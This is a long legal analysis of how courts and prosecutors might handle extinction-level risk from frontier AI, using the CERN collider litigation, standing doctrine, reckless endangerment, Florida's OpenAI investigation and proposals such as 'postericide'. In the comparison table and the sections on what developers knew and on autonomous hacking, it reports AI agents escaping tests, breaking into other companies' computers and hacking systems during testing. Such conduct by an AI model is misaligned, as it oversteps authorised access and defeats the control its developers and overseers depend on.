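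A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to limit its collider to energies that older machines had used. She relied on the constitutional right to life, which obliges the German state to protect people from serious dangers. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) refused to take her case, but the judges explained when the state must act.

They said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability that triggers the state's duty to protect people. If a scientific project might cause an apocalypse, that outcome must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science. If scientists seriously discuss such a danger, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part in the project. People have to live only with the uncertainty that remains beyond reasonable doubt,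 since science can never prove that something is impossible.

This was a demanding standard for CERN, but the woman still lost. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the BVerfG found she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. Some of her theories had never been published or even worked out in outline. She had asked the government to disprove her warning, but she had to support it first. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how the experiment could cause it. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a later German ruling reached the same conclusion.

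The German approach solves much of the problem with multiplying tiny probabilities. A plaintiff must first produce a coherent, informed argument that deals with the obvious objections. After that, the graver the harm, the lower the probability they have to show.

### Judging experts who have a stake in the answer

A judge may still have to decide which scientists to believe. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges screen expert evidence by asking, among other things, whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson argues that these questions work badly for a doomsday machine, because proving the black hole theory by experiment would destroy the Earth. General acceptance also means little when the field consists of people whose careers depend on the machine, since nobody would have built it if they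 had accepted the danger.

Johnson suggests that judges examine the scientists and how they work instead of trying to settle the science. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing, whether the calculations may contain mistakes, whether group pressure or self-deception has distorted people's judgement, and whether anyone stands to gain from a particular answer. Investigators did something similar after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, when they blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

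CERN did not do well on the question about changing theories. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the safety case rested partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, which dangerous black holes should already have destroyed.

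On mistakes, Johnson uses an argument by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's figure is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full chance of disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total chance of disaster is then about 1 in 10 million, roughly 100 times their figure. Serious mistakes do happen. In 1954 US scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT, but it released three times as much because they had overlooked a reaction in its fuel.

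The formula has its own weakness, because nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed proof that a machine is safe does not show that the machine is dangerous. The method can still stop a judge from treating "one in a billion" as a fact.

In an AI case, the judge should ask both sides the same questions. Developers' employees may own very valuable shares and face pressure to release products, which could lead them to play down the danger. Researchers who entered the field because they feared AI also have reasons to find the danger they expected. Lawyers could request the companies' internal messages and risk assessments to see who believed what, and when. Johnson thinks this power to compel evidence lets a court understand the dispute better than an outsider could from published papers.

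### Standing to sue over a future harm

Federal courts will not consider any of this evidence unless the plaintiff has standing. The US Constitution limits them to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because the interception was not "certainly impending". Some had paid for flights to avoid using the telephone, but the court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a danger that is too speculative.

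The court also acknowledged that in some cases a "substantial risk" of harm had been enough. It is unclear how large the risk must be. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably become ill. That reasoning doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, because either every member would die or none would.

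*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) treats damages and injunctions differently when a harm has not yet happened. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that the rest could not recover damages for the risk that someone might have seen their files. It compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. But the Court also said that a person facing a future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The diner in the roulette example would therefore lose a federal suit for damages afterwards, but might have had standing to seek an injunction beforehand.

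Climate cases suggest that federal judges will be cautious. In June 2026 an appeals court rejected a suit by 22 young people against three presidential orders promoting fossil fuels (ELR, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 2026). The judges found the plaintiffs' injuries too speculative to trace to the orders (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit*, 2026). Someone suing over AI risk could point to a particular company's training run as a more direct cause, but would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

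These limits do not bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent clause, and an attorney general who sues there for public nuisance represents the public and does not have to show a personal injury. A developer gains little by moving such a case to federal court and then arguing that nobody has standing, because a federal court that lacks jurisdiction must send the case back to state court.

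### How AI differs from the collider

The collider's defenders argued that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with similar or greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calculates that it would take about a million such colliders to match the number of these natural collisions. AI developers cannot make a similar argument, because there is no comparable natural record for superintelligent machines.

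| | Large Hadron Collider | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Detailed physics, supported by cosmic rays and old stars | No accepted theory of how a superintelligent system would behave |
| Expert opinion | A small minority said that nobody had disproved their scenarios | The median expert in LEAP's survey put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 1% to 5% by 2050 |
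| Incidents | No collision had produced a growing black hole | Agents have escaped from tests and attacked other companies' computers |
| Developers' view | "No basis for any concerns" | Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks", and one of its senior researchers puts the chance of extinction above 10% |

The most important difference between CERN and AI is what the developers themselves say about the danger. CERN's physicists had a motive to call their collider safe and did so, but many AI researchers say that their work could kill everyone, despite having a similar motive. Even if some are exaggerating to attract attention, a developer could hardly persuade a judge that outsiders had imagined the danger.

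The incidents are weaker evidence. They show that developers sometimes lose control of their systems, but breaking into a website is a long way from killing eight billion people. The attacks also ended, and attacks by a more capable system might not.

The choice of legal test could matter more than any dispute among experts. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could probably meet the German requirement of a coherent and supported warning, and no developer could currently show that catastrophe is "practically excluded". The same plaintiff would probably lose under the test that the Illinois court used for the chemical dump, because most experts do not think extinction is highly probable.

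### The danger of stopping everything

Courts have long worried that preventive orders could block progress. In 1892 a New York judge refused to stop blasting that had already damaged a neighbour's property, because treating blasting in the city as unlawful would "put an end to all public improvements". The German judges in the collider case had a similar worry about research, writing that if a warning tailored to one experiment were enough to stop it, opponents could block any project they liked. The collider did not destroy the Earth, and it found the Higgs boson, which physicists had sought for decades.

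Courts can answer part of this objection by requiring evidence before they weigh the harm, as they already do in ordinary cases. In an Illinois dispute over a sand mine, summarised by the state's bar association, an appeals court threw out some of the neighbours' claims about future harm because they stated conclusions without enough facts. It let other claims proceed because they described the planned hours of mining and use of explosives. A plaintiff who names a model, its dangerous abilities and the missing safeguards has a better claim than one who says only that AI is frightening.

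But a well-supported fear can turn out to be wrong, and an order based on it would do harm. If a halt delayed a cure for cancer by a year, people who might have lived would die. A judge can reduce this harm by ordering the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger, such as a limit on a model's access to the internet, and by reviewing the order as evidence comes in. If nobody knows another way to remove the danger, that measure may be a complete halt.

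### Developers outside the court's reach

CERN's legal position shows how hard it can be for one country's courts to stop a global danger. Treaties protected CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. Johnson thought a court in Illinois could have heard a case, because a laboratory there processed much of the collider's data, but a US judge had no obvious way to shut down a collider near Geneva.

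American courts have much more power over American AI developers than over foreign ones. An injunction binds an American company wherever it operates, so OpenAI could not escape one by moving its training to Norway. A judge could perhaps block a Chinese developer's sales to American customers or seize its property in the United States, but could not stop its training in China.

An injunction that halts one American company might only let a foreign rival take the lead. If the rival were less careful, the order could increase the risk of extinction. This concern is weaker if the rival is far behind or depends on copying American models, since stopping the leader would then slow both. A judge would also need evidence of the rival's progress and dependence, and much of it would concern companies that were not in court.

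## Reckless endangerment and whether an AI developer could commit it

A prosecutor in a reckless endangerment case must prove that the defendant knowingly exposed other people to a serious danger without a good enough reason. The prosecutor does not have to show that harm was likely, as a plaintiff seeking an injunction usually does. The crime is complete as soon as the danger exists, even if no one is ever hurt, so prosecutors could in principle charge an AI developer before a catastrophe. No such charge had become public by early December 2026.

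### The Model Penal Code offences

Many states took their endangerment laws from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 2.02, a person is reckless about a harm if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their conduct will cause it. Taking the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given what the defendant knew and was trying to do.

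Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, to act recklessly in a way that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. If the defendant knowingly pointed a gun at someone, the court presumes both danger and recklessness, even if the defendant believed the gun was empty. Some states add a more serious version. New York makes it a felony to recklessly create "a grave risk of death" while showing depraved indifference to human life, according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*.

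Section 220.2 makes it a felony to cause a catastrophe and a misdemeanour to recklessly risk one while using fire, explosives or other dangerous means. Those means include floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material and any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Pennsylvania's version, in FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, is much the same, except that risking a catastrophe is a felony there and carries up to seven years in prison.

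Pennsylvania prosecutors used this law against two men who had kept a nightclub open on a Philadelphia pier despite warnings that the pier might collapse. The pier fell into the Delaware River in May 2000, killing three women. Lower courts threw out the charge of risking a catastrophe, but the state's highest court restored it in 2005. The charge did not depend on the deaths, so the men could have faced it even if the pier had fallen after all the customers had gone home.

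A prosecutor could argue that a dangerous AI model is another means of causing widespread injury. The developer would reply that everything else on the list is a physical force or substance, and that judges read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. Section 211.2 avoids this dispute because it covers any kind of conduct.

Location is a more practical obstacle. Congress has never created a general offence of reckless endangerment, so a state would have to prosecute. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has no general offence either. Prosecutors elsewhere might claim jurisdiction over a model that a company trained in a local data centre. Texas and Tennessee host very large data centres, but their statutes require the danger to be imminent. The danger from a model that might help to build a deadly successor in three years would probably not meet that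 requirement.

### How likely the harm has to be

In 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer at Vail in Colorado, skied straight down a steep, bumpy slope after his shift. Witnesses described him as out of control, leaning back with his arms spread. He flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb, killing him. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. Two lower courts rejected the charge, and the second reasoned that skiing too fast is less than 50% likely to kill anyone.

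In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court sent a skier to trial for manslaughter over a fatal collision with another skier. Manslaughter requires a death and reckless endangerment does not, but Colorado defines recklessness the same way for both. The court held that whether a risk is substantial depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If someone loads one bullet into a revolver, aims at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the risk is substantial even though the chance of death is at most one in six. The risk from Hall's skiing was presumably much smaller. A detective who had worked in the county for 11 years knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain.

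A one-in-six chance of killing one person equals about 0.17 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, about 480 million times as many. If a court has to consider the size of the harm, it could hardly call the extinction risk insubstantial just because 1% is less than one in six.

However, the Colorado court didn't tell jurors to multiply the probability of death by the number of deaths. A 1 in 48 billion chance of extinction also amounts to 0.17 expected deaths, and no jury would send anyone to prison for that. But a 1% risk seems substantial even without multiplying. Firing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at one stranger would create a 1% chance of death, and few jurors would excuse the shooter because death was unlikely.

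Prosecutors do not have to identify a particular victim, but they may have to show that somebody was in danger. In *People v. Griego*, the Colorado Supreme Court (2018) ruled in favour of a drunk driver charged with attempted reckless manslaughter and assault. Because of the traffic conditions, the driver had not put any particular person at risk, and the court held that a danger to the public in the abstract was not enough. Extinction risk would meet this requirement, since it endangers everyone alive.

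### Whether the gun was loaded

Nobody can calculate the risk from an AI model the way they can calculate the risk in Russian roulette, by counting the revolver's chambers. The jury would still have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation for this standard, that the law loses its "moral force" if people suspect that courts are condemning the innocent.

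The jury would not have to be sure that the model would have killed anyone, but it is unclear what they would have to be sure of. Suppose the jurors think there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right and the model carried a 10% risk of extinction, and an 80% chance that the optimists are right and it carried none. They would then put the overall chance of extinction at 2%, which is like firing a revolver with one bullet in 50 chambers, but they would also think the model was probably harmless.

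These jurors could convict if risk means the chance of harm given what people knew at the time, but they would have to acquit if it means a danger that was really there, because they think there is an 80% chance that there was no such danger. Courts have faced a similar question about guns, and some states' courts hold that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment because the victim was never in danger. The Model Penal Code's wording favours the prosecution here, since it covers conduct that "may place" someone in danger and presumes danger when someone points a gun at another person, even if the gun might be empty.

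The difference matters because any trial would take place after the model had run for months without killing everyone. The defence would argue that the model, like an unloaded gun, had never put anyone in danger. The prosecution could not check this directly and would have to rely on tests, incidents and the company's own records.

### What the developer knew

A person is reckless if they know about a danger and go ahead anyway, while someone who fails to notice it is at most negligent. The Colorado court pointed out that prosecutors cannot prove this knowledge directly unless the defendant admits it, so juries usually have to infer it from the defendant's training and experience. The court cited a Wyoming shooting in which the defendant had been an army rifleman and machine gunner, and both the army and his father had taught him not to point a gun at anyone.

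Amodei's 25% estimate and Anthropic's warning to investors come unusually close to an admission of the risk. Hubinger's estimate helps to show that Anthropic's executives had been warned of it, though not that they agreed.

A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant knew about the danger from particular conduct, such as training a certain model in a certain month. If the chief executive had read an internal memo with a 2% risk estimate for that training run, the memo would be much better evidence than any interview.

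Relying on public estimates would also penalise honesty. An executive who admits to a 10% risk gives prosecutors part of their case, while one who sincerely but foolishly believes that AI is harmless is not reckless. Company lawyers would soon tell everyone to stop giving estimates. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the facts as if they knew them. That might apply to an executive who told staff not to assess the risk, but not to one who sincerely believed that AI was harmless.

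Hall's trial shows that recklessness can be hard to prove. The jury convicted him only of criminally negligent homicide, according to the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Hall* (2002). That offence applies to someone who should have recognised the danger but did not, so the jurors apparently doubted that a trained ski racer had realised he might kill someone.

Repeated warnings can make the case easier to prove. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Marjorie Knoller and her husband had seen about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs threatened people or animals or got out of control. People had told Knoller to muzzle and train the dogs, and she admitted she lacked the strength to hold them. A jury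 convicted her of second-degree murder, and California's highest court held that the prosecution had to show that she was aware she was endangering someone's life, but did not have to show that death was highly probable.

OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents 80 or more times during testing, which is similar to the number of earlier incidents with Knoller's dogs. But the dogs had already bitten a neighbour, so it was obvious that they might seriously hurt someone. OpenAI's agents had broken into computer systems, which proves that they could escape and do damage, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew they might kill.

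### Benefits, safeguards and rivals

Even a large and obvious risk is not criminal if the defendant had a good enough reason for taking it. For example, the Colorado court said a surgeon is not reckless for performing an operation with a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. A developer might similarly argue that the risk of building AI is justified because it could cure cancer or prevent a pandemic.

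The comparison to a dying patient is weak because humanity is not dying, and developers could wait until they knew how to make the technology safer. But the prosecutor has to convince every juror that the risk was unjustifiable, and some jurors may have relatives whom AI might help. Jurors may also wonder why legislators who have heard the warnings have not banned the work if the danger is so clear.

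Safety work is a better defence because it bears directly on whether the developer departed grossly from reasonable conduct. Courts look at what the defendant did, not only at the general type of activity. The Colorado court observed that installing a heater is normally safe, but that a Connecticut court had found a substantial risk of death when someone wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and made other basic mistakes. Training an AI model sounds just as ordinary as installing a heater, but not when it involves giving hundreds of hacking agents a way onto the internet and leaving them unwatched.

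A prosecutor would have the strongest case against a developer that left out a safeguard its competitors use. The case would be much harder against a developer that used every known safeguard on a system that nobody knows how to control, because the prosecutor would have to argue that a law-abiding person would not have built the system at all.

Developers would also point to their rivals. Suppose a careless company will build superintelligence if a careful one doesn't, and the chance of extinction is 10% if the careless company builds it first and 6% if the careful one does. By building it first, the careful company would reduce expected deaths by 320 million. This looks more like the surgeon's choice, because every option is dangerous and the company has picked the least dangerous one.

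A jury would have reason to doubt those figures. Every developer can claim to be the safest, but at most one can be right. A new competitor may also make the others hurry, which could raise the risk they pose from 10% to 12%. In addition, section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code prevents defendants from using the lesser-evil defence against a charge based on recklessness if they recklessly helped to create the situation that forced the choice. A company that started or sped up the race might therefore lose the defence.

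### Fair notice

Due process requires a criminal statute to give people fair warning of what it forbids. Robinson's *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* argues that endangerment laws do this poorly. Codes based on the Model Penal Code describe the state of mind that makes someone guilty of taking a risk, but do not specify which risks people may not take.

People usually know from custom which risks they may take. They may drive to work, for example, but may not fire a rifle towards a playground. No such custom exists for training a frontier model. The leading companies all do it openly, so a developer could argue that it behaved as others in its position do and could not have known that its conduct was a crime.

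In civil cases, courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although few other tugs carried radios. A criminal court would hesitate to do the same, because that would mean sending people to prison for following common practice. A norm might still develop from AI companies' own rules. If a developer's published policy required it to stop training at a certain danger level, and its executives knowingly ignored that policy, they would struggle to argue that they had no warning.

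Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes enormous fines for developing unsafe AI and rewards for people who report it, argues that risking humanity "even slightly" should be a crime, and suggests leaving the exact definition of the offence "a little fuzzy". A court would probably strike down a vague criminal law, and one that covered even the slightest risk could apply to almost any AI research.

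A legislature could solve the problem as legislatures did with drunk driving. Most US states make it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, so prosecutors do not have to show that a particular drunk driver was dangerous. A statute could forbid training a model above a stated size without a licence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the developer trained a model above that size and had no licence, and the dispute over extinction risk would take place in the legislature.

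### Company, officer or engineer

Prosecutors could charge the company itself. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict a company of most offences, because it requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

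In the best-known attempt to convict a company of recklessness, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a 1978 crash, killing three teenagers. They argued that Ford's executives knew the tank's design was flawed and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Ford faced a fine of at most $30,000, so a conviction would have mattered to it only because of the publicity.

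An individual executive has more to fear than the company, since a judge can send a person to jail. The most natural defendant would be a chief executive who read a frightening risk assessment and approved the training run anyway, because that person knew of the danger and had the power to stop it. In many companies, though, different people have the knowledge and the power. An engineer may see warning signs that never reach the board, and a prosecutor usually can't combine the engineer's knowledge with the chief executive's decision to convict either of them.

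Pennsylvania has a related offence, set out in PocketLaw's *Failure to prevent catastrophe*. Someone who "did or assented to" an act that threatens a catastrophe commits a misdemeanour if they then knowingly or recklessly fail to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A director who voted for a training run and later ignored evidence that the model was escaping control might be guilty, even though other people did the training.

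Charging engineers would often be unfair and might make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers usually know the most about the risk of any employees, so prosecutors could most easily prove that they were aware of it. Charging them would give the people most worried about AI a reason to leave or to stop writing down what they find.

Prosecutors can charge a junior worker rather than the company. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

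Just Security considers it unlikely for now that developers will face criminal charges for harm their models cause, but expects the risk to grow as the dangers become better understood, particularly for companies that suppress internal warnings. The US Justice Department has also sounded reluctant. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Reckless endangerment does not require ill intent, however, and state prosecutors would bring the charge.

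Autonomous hacking raises similar doubts. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts see an "extremely high burden" for any criminal case over the 2026 break-ins, because nobody appears to have designed the models to hack into other companies. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage, even if they didn't want it to hurt anyone. His example is close to the definition of recklessness, but hacking laws usually require that the defendant meant to get into the computer, or at least knew about it.

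### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a mass shooting. On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured several others. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the investigation on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

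Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT advised the gunman on weapons, timing and location, and said he was considering whether OpenAI itself was criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Florida's prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to hurt themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. These records could help them decide whether to charge individuals.

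They are relying on the law of aiding and abetting, under which someone who helps or advises a criminal can be as guilty as the criminal. This fits OpenAI poorly, because aiding and abetting generally requires an intention to help the crime succeed, and nothing public suggests that anyone at the company wanted a shooting. Comparing ChatGPT to a person also assumes what Uthmeier has to prove. ChatGPT cannot be guilty of murder, so there is no guilt to pass on to OpenAI unless a human employee had the necessary intention. In a separate civil suit by a woman who blames ChatGPT for the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

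Reckless endangerment would suit the facts better, because Uthmeier would have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT might help a killer and unjustifiably ignored that risk, not that the company wanted anyone to die. But Florida does not have the Model Penal Code's version of the offence.

Uthmeier has indirectly acknowledged that the existing law may not be enough. In September he proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The state constitution protects against retroactive punishment, so he could not apply such a law to a shooting in 2025. He won a full term in November, so he can continue the investigation. No charges against OpenAI had become public by early December 2026.

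Uthmeier mentioned extinction when he first announced, on April 9, that he was looking into OpenAI. In a video quoted in Jacksonville Today's *Florida's attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026), he said AI should advance mankind, "not lead to an existential crisis or our ultimate demise". Nothing prosecutors have since demanded from the company concerns that danger.

### Other laws against endangering the public

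Several places that lack the Model Penal Code offence punish similar conduct under older or broader laws.

| Law | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, culpable negligence (section 784.05) | The defendant exposed someone to injury through extreme carelessness | 60 days |
| California, criminal public nuisance (Penal Code sections 370 and 372) | The defendant committed or maintained a public nuisance | 6 months |
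| Canada, common nuisance (Criminal Code section 180) | An unlawful act or breach of a legal duty endangered the public's lives, safety or health | 2 years |
| England and Wales, public nuisance (Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, section 78) | The defendant intentionally or recklessly created a risk of serious harm to the public | 10 years |

Convicting a developer may be easier in Florida, where the standard jury instructions require only that the defendant should have known of the danger. A developer who sincerely believed its AI was safe could therefore be guilty. But the instructions also describe culpable negligence as conduct "likely" to cause death or great bodily injury. A 1% chance of extinction might not meet that test, just as it might not meet the test for a preliminary injunction. The penalty of sixty days in jail is also small for conduct that endangers humanity.

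California defines criminal public nuisance in nearly the same way as civil public nuisance, so a prosecutor would face the same disputes about public rights and causation as in a civil case, and would have to meet a higher standard of proof. A separate section may be more useful to prosecutors. If a district attorney gives written notice to remove a public nuisance from a property, anyone who leaves it there commits a new offence every day. A district attorney could try this against a company running a dangerous model in a California data centre. After receiving the notice, the company could not claim that it had no warning, provided a court agreed that the model was a nuisance.

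Canadian courts have convicted someone for creating a deadly danger that harmed nobody. The defendant in *R v Thornton* (1993) donated blood to the Red Cross knowing he had tested positive for HIV. Routine screening caught the donation, so no patient received it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his conviction for common nuisance. Ontario's appeal court had reasoned that when the possible harm is catastrophic, even a slight risk endangers the public. That reasoning would help a prosecutor in a case about extinction risk more than anything in *People v. Hall*.

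The Canadian prosecutor would also have to show that the developer broke a law or a legal duty. The Criminal Code may supply that duty, since it requires anyone who does a lawful act that may endanger life to use reasonable knowledge, skill and care. Thornton broke this duty by giving blood he knew was infected. A developer that took every known precaution could argue that it had met the duty, so the case would again depend on whether building something nobody knows how to control can be consistent with reasonable care.

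English law looks the most promising for prosecutors. In 2022, Parliament replaced the common law offence of public nuisance with a statute that covers anyone who recklessly creates a risk of serious harm to the public, including death. Under English law, a defendant is reckless if they knew of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it. The prosecutor need not show that the risk was "substantial" or that taking it was a "gross deviation". A defendant can escape conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, so a developer whose excuse is the benefits of AI might have to prove those benefits to the jury. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law could apply to at least one frontier developer.

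Prosecutors have mainly used the English offence against protesters. In 2024 a judge jailed five climate activists for four to five years for planning to block the motorway around London, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Parliament passed the statute with disruptive protests in mind, and a court might be reluctant to apply it to a lawful industry that the government wants to encourage, even if the wording allows it.

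### An international crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime called "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction, or near extinction, of humanity. Like reckless endangerment, it would not require anyone to have died. An international court would try the individuals responsible, who could include political leaders and company executives.

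McKinnon's main concern is climate change, but AI would be an easier case in some respects. Billions of people contribute to global warming, and no single company's emissions would cause extinction, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A prosecutor could identify the executives who approved a particular training run. An international crime would also reflect the fact that the victims live everywhere, and it could in principle apply to a developer in Beijing as well as one in San Francisco.

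The phrase "fit to bring about" would raise the same problem as the gun that might be empty. Scientists know how a large nuclear war could bring humanity close to extinction, but they disagree about whether any particular AI model could. McKinnon's definition also doesn't specify how probable extinction has to be. A court would still need to weigh likelihood and harm, much as in *People v. Hall*, and it would need evidence about a kind of system that has never existed before.

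Jurisdiction would be a greater difficulty. The obvious place for such a trial is the International Criminal Court, but an amendment that adds a new crime to its treaty binds only the member states that accept it, and neither the United States nor China is a member. The court can sometimes try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. If the crime were murder, deaths in a member state such as France might provide that connection. Postericide requires no victims, so foreign courts would have less connection to the case. The crime would be complete as soon as someone endangered humanity, and an American developer would probably do that in the United States.

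Governments would also worry that a crime of recklessly risking near extinction could apply to leaders who keep nuclear missiles ready to launch. Britain and France belong to the court and have nuclear weapons, so they would have a strong reason to reject the amendment or demand an exception. For AI, it would probably be quicker for the United States and China to pass their own criminal laws, since most frontier developers are in those two countries.

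## Why paying for harm afterwards fails at extinction

Damages are paid after the harm, and extinction would leave no plaintiff, no court and no developer able to pay. The lack of a plaintiff is a problem only at or near extinction, but a developer would run out of money after a far smaller disaster. Prosecutors, by contrast, could charge someone with endangering humanity while there were still courts to hold the trial.

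### Who can sue over a death

English law once gave a dead person's family almost nothing. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a husband and wife were passengers on a stagecoach that overturned, and she died of her injuries about a month later. When he sued the coach's owners, Lord Ellenborough told the jury that a civil court could not treat a person's death as an injury. The husband could recover only for his own bruises and for the loss of his wife's company until she died. A careless coach company might therefore pay less for killing a passenger than for crippling one. Parliament changed the rule in 1846, and every US state has since done the same.

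US states allow two kinds of claim after a fatal accident. A survival claim is the one the victim could have brought if they had lived. It passes to their estate and covers losses such as medical bills and, in most states, pain before death. A wrongful-death claim compensates close relatives for losses such as the victim's income and companionship. If a careless driver hits a father who dies after two days in hospital, the father's estate can claim for the hospital bill and the two days of pain. His wife and children can claim for the decades of support he would have given them.

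Courts in most states award nothing for the years of life a victim loses, so the damages for killing a retired person with no close family can be very small. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) lists changing the damages for loss of life among reforms that might make AI developers more careful.

Both kinds of claim need somebody alive to bring them. An estate needs an executor and someone to inherit. If a victim has no heirs, the property usually goes to the state, but extinction would leave no state to receive it.

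Wrongful-death claims would start to disappear even in disasters short of extinction. Suppose a disaster kills 99% of people at random, and each victim had five relatives who could have sued. The chance that at least one of the five survives is about 5%, so roughly 95% of the deaths would leave nobody able to sue. If the disaster killed only 1% of people, almost every victim would have a surviving relative who could sue.

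### People who are never born

Extinction would also prevent every future birth, and people who are never born have no claim. The law does protect some people who did not exist when the defendant made its mistake. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court let a child sue a hospital for giving her mother, then 13, the wrong type of blood more than eight years before the child was born. The mother's reaction to the blood later harmed the child in the womb.

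That child could sue because she existed by the time of the lawsuit. A company whose chemical injures children conceived ten years from now might have to compensate them too. If the chemical instead makes the would-be parents infertile, only the parents have a claim.

Courts have occasionally let people sue on behalf of future generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to do so in a suit to cancel logging licences. They wanted to save the forests and did not ask for damages. Someone could try a similar suit over AI, but only before the catastrophe.

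The omission could be enormous. If 100 million people were born each year for another 10,000 years, extinction today would prevent a trillion lives, 125 times the present population. Some philosophers think that never existing harms no one, because nobody is there to miss out, while others think the loss of future generations is the worst thing about extinction.

### Shavell's model of a firm that cannot pay

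Shavell explained the effect of limited assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm has assets A and may cause a loss L with probability p. If the loss is smaller than its assets, it pays the whole loss. If the loss is larger, it pays everything it has and no more. The amount it expects to pay is therefore:

p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two sums.

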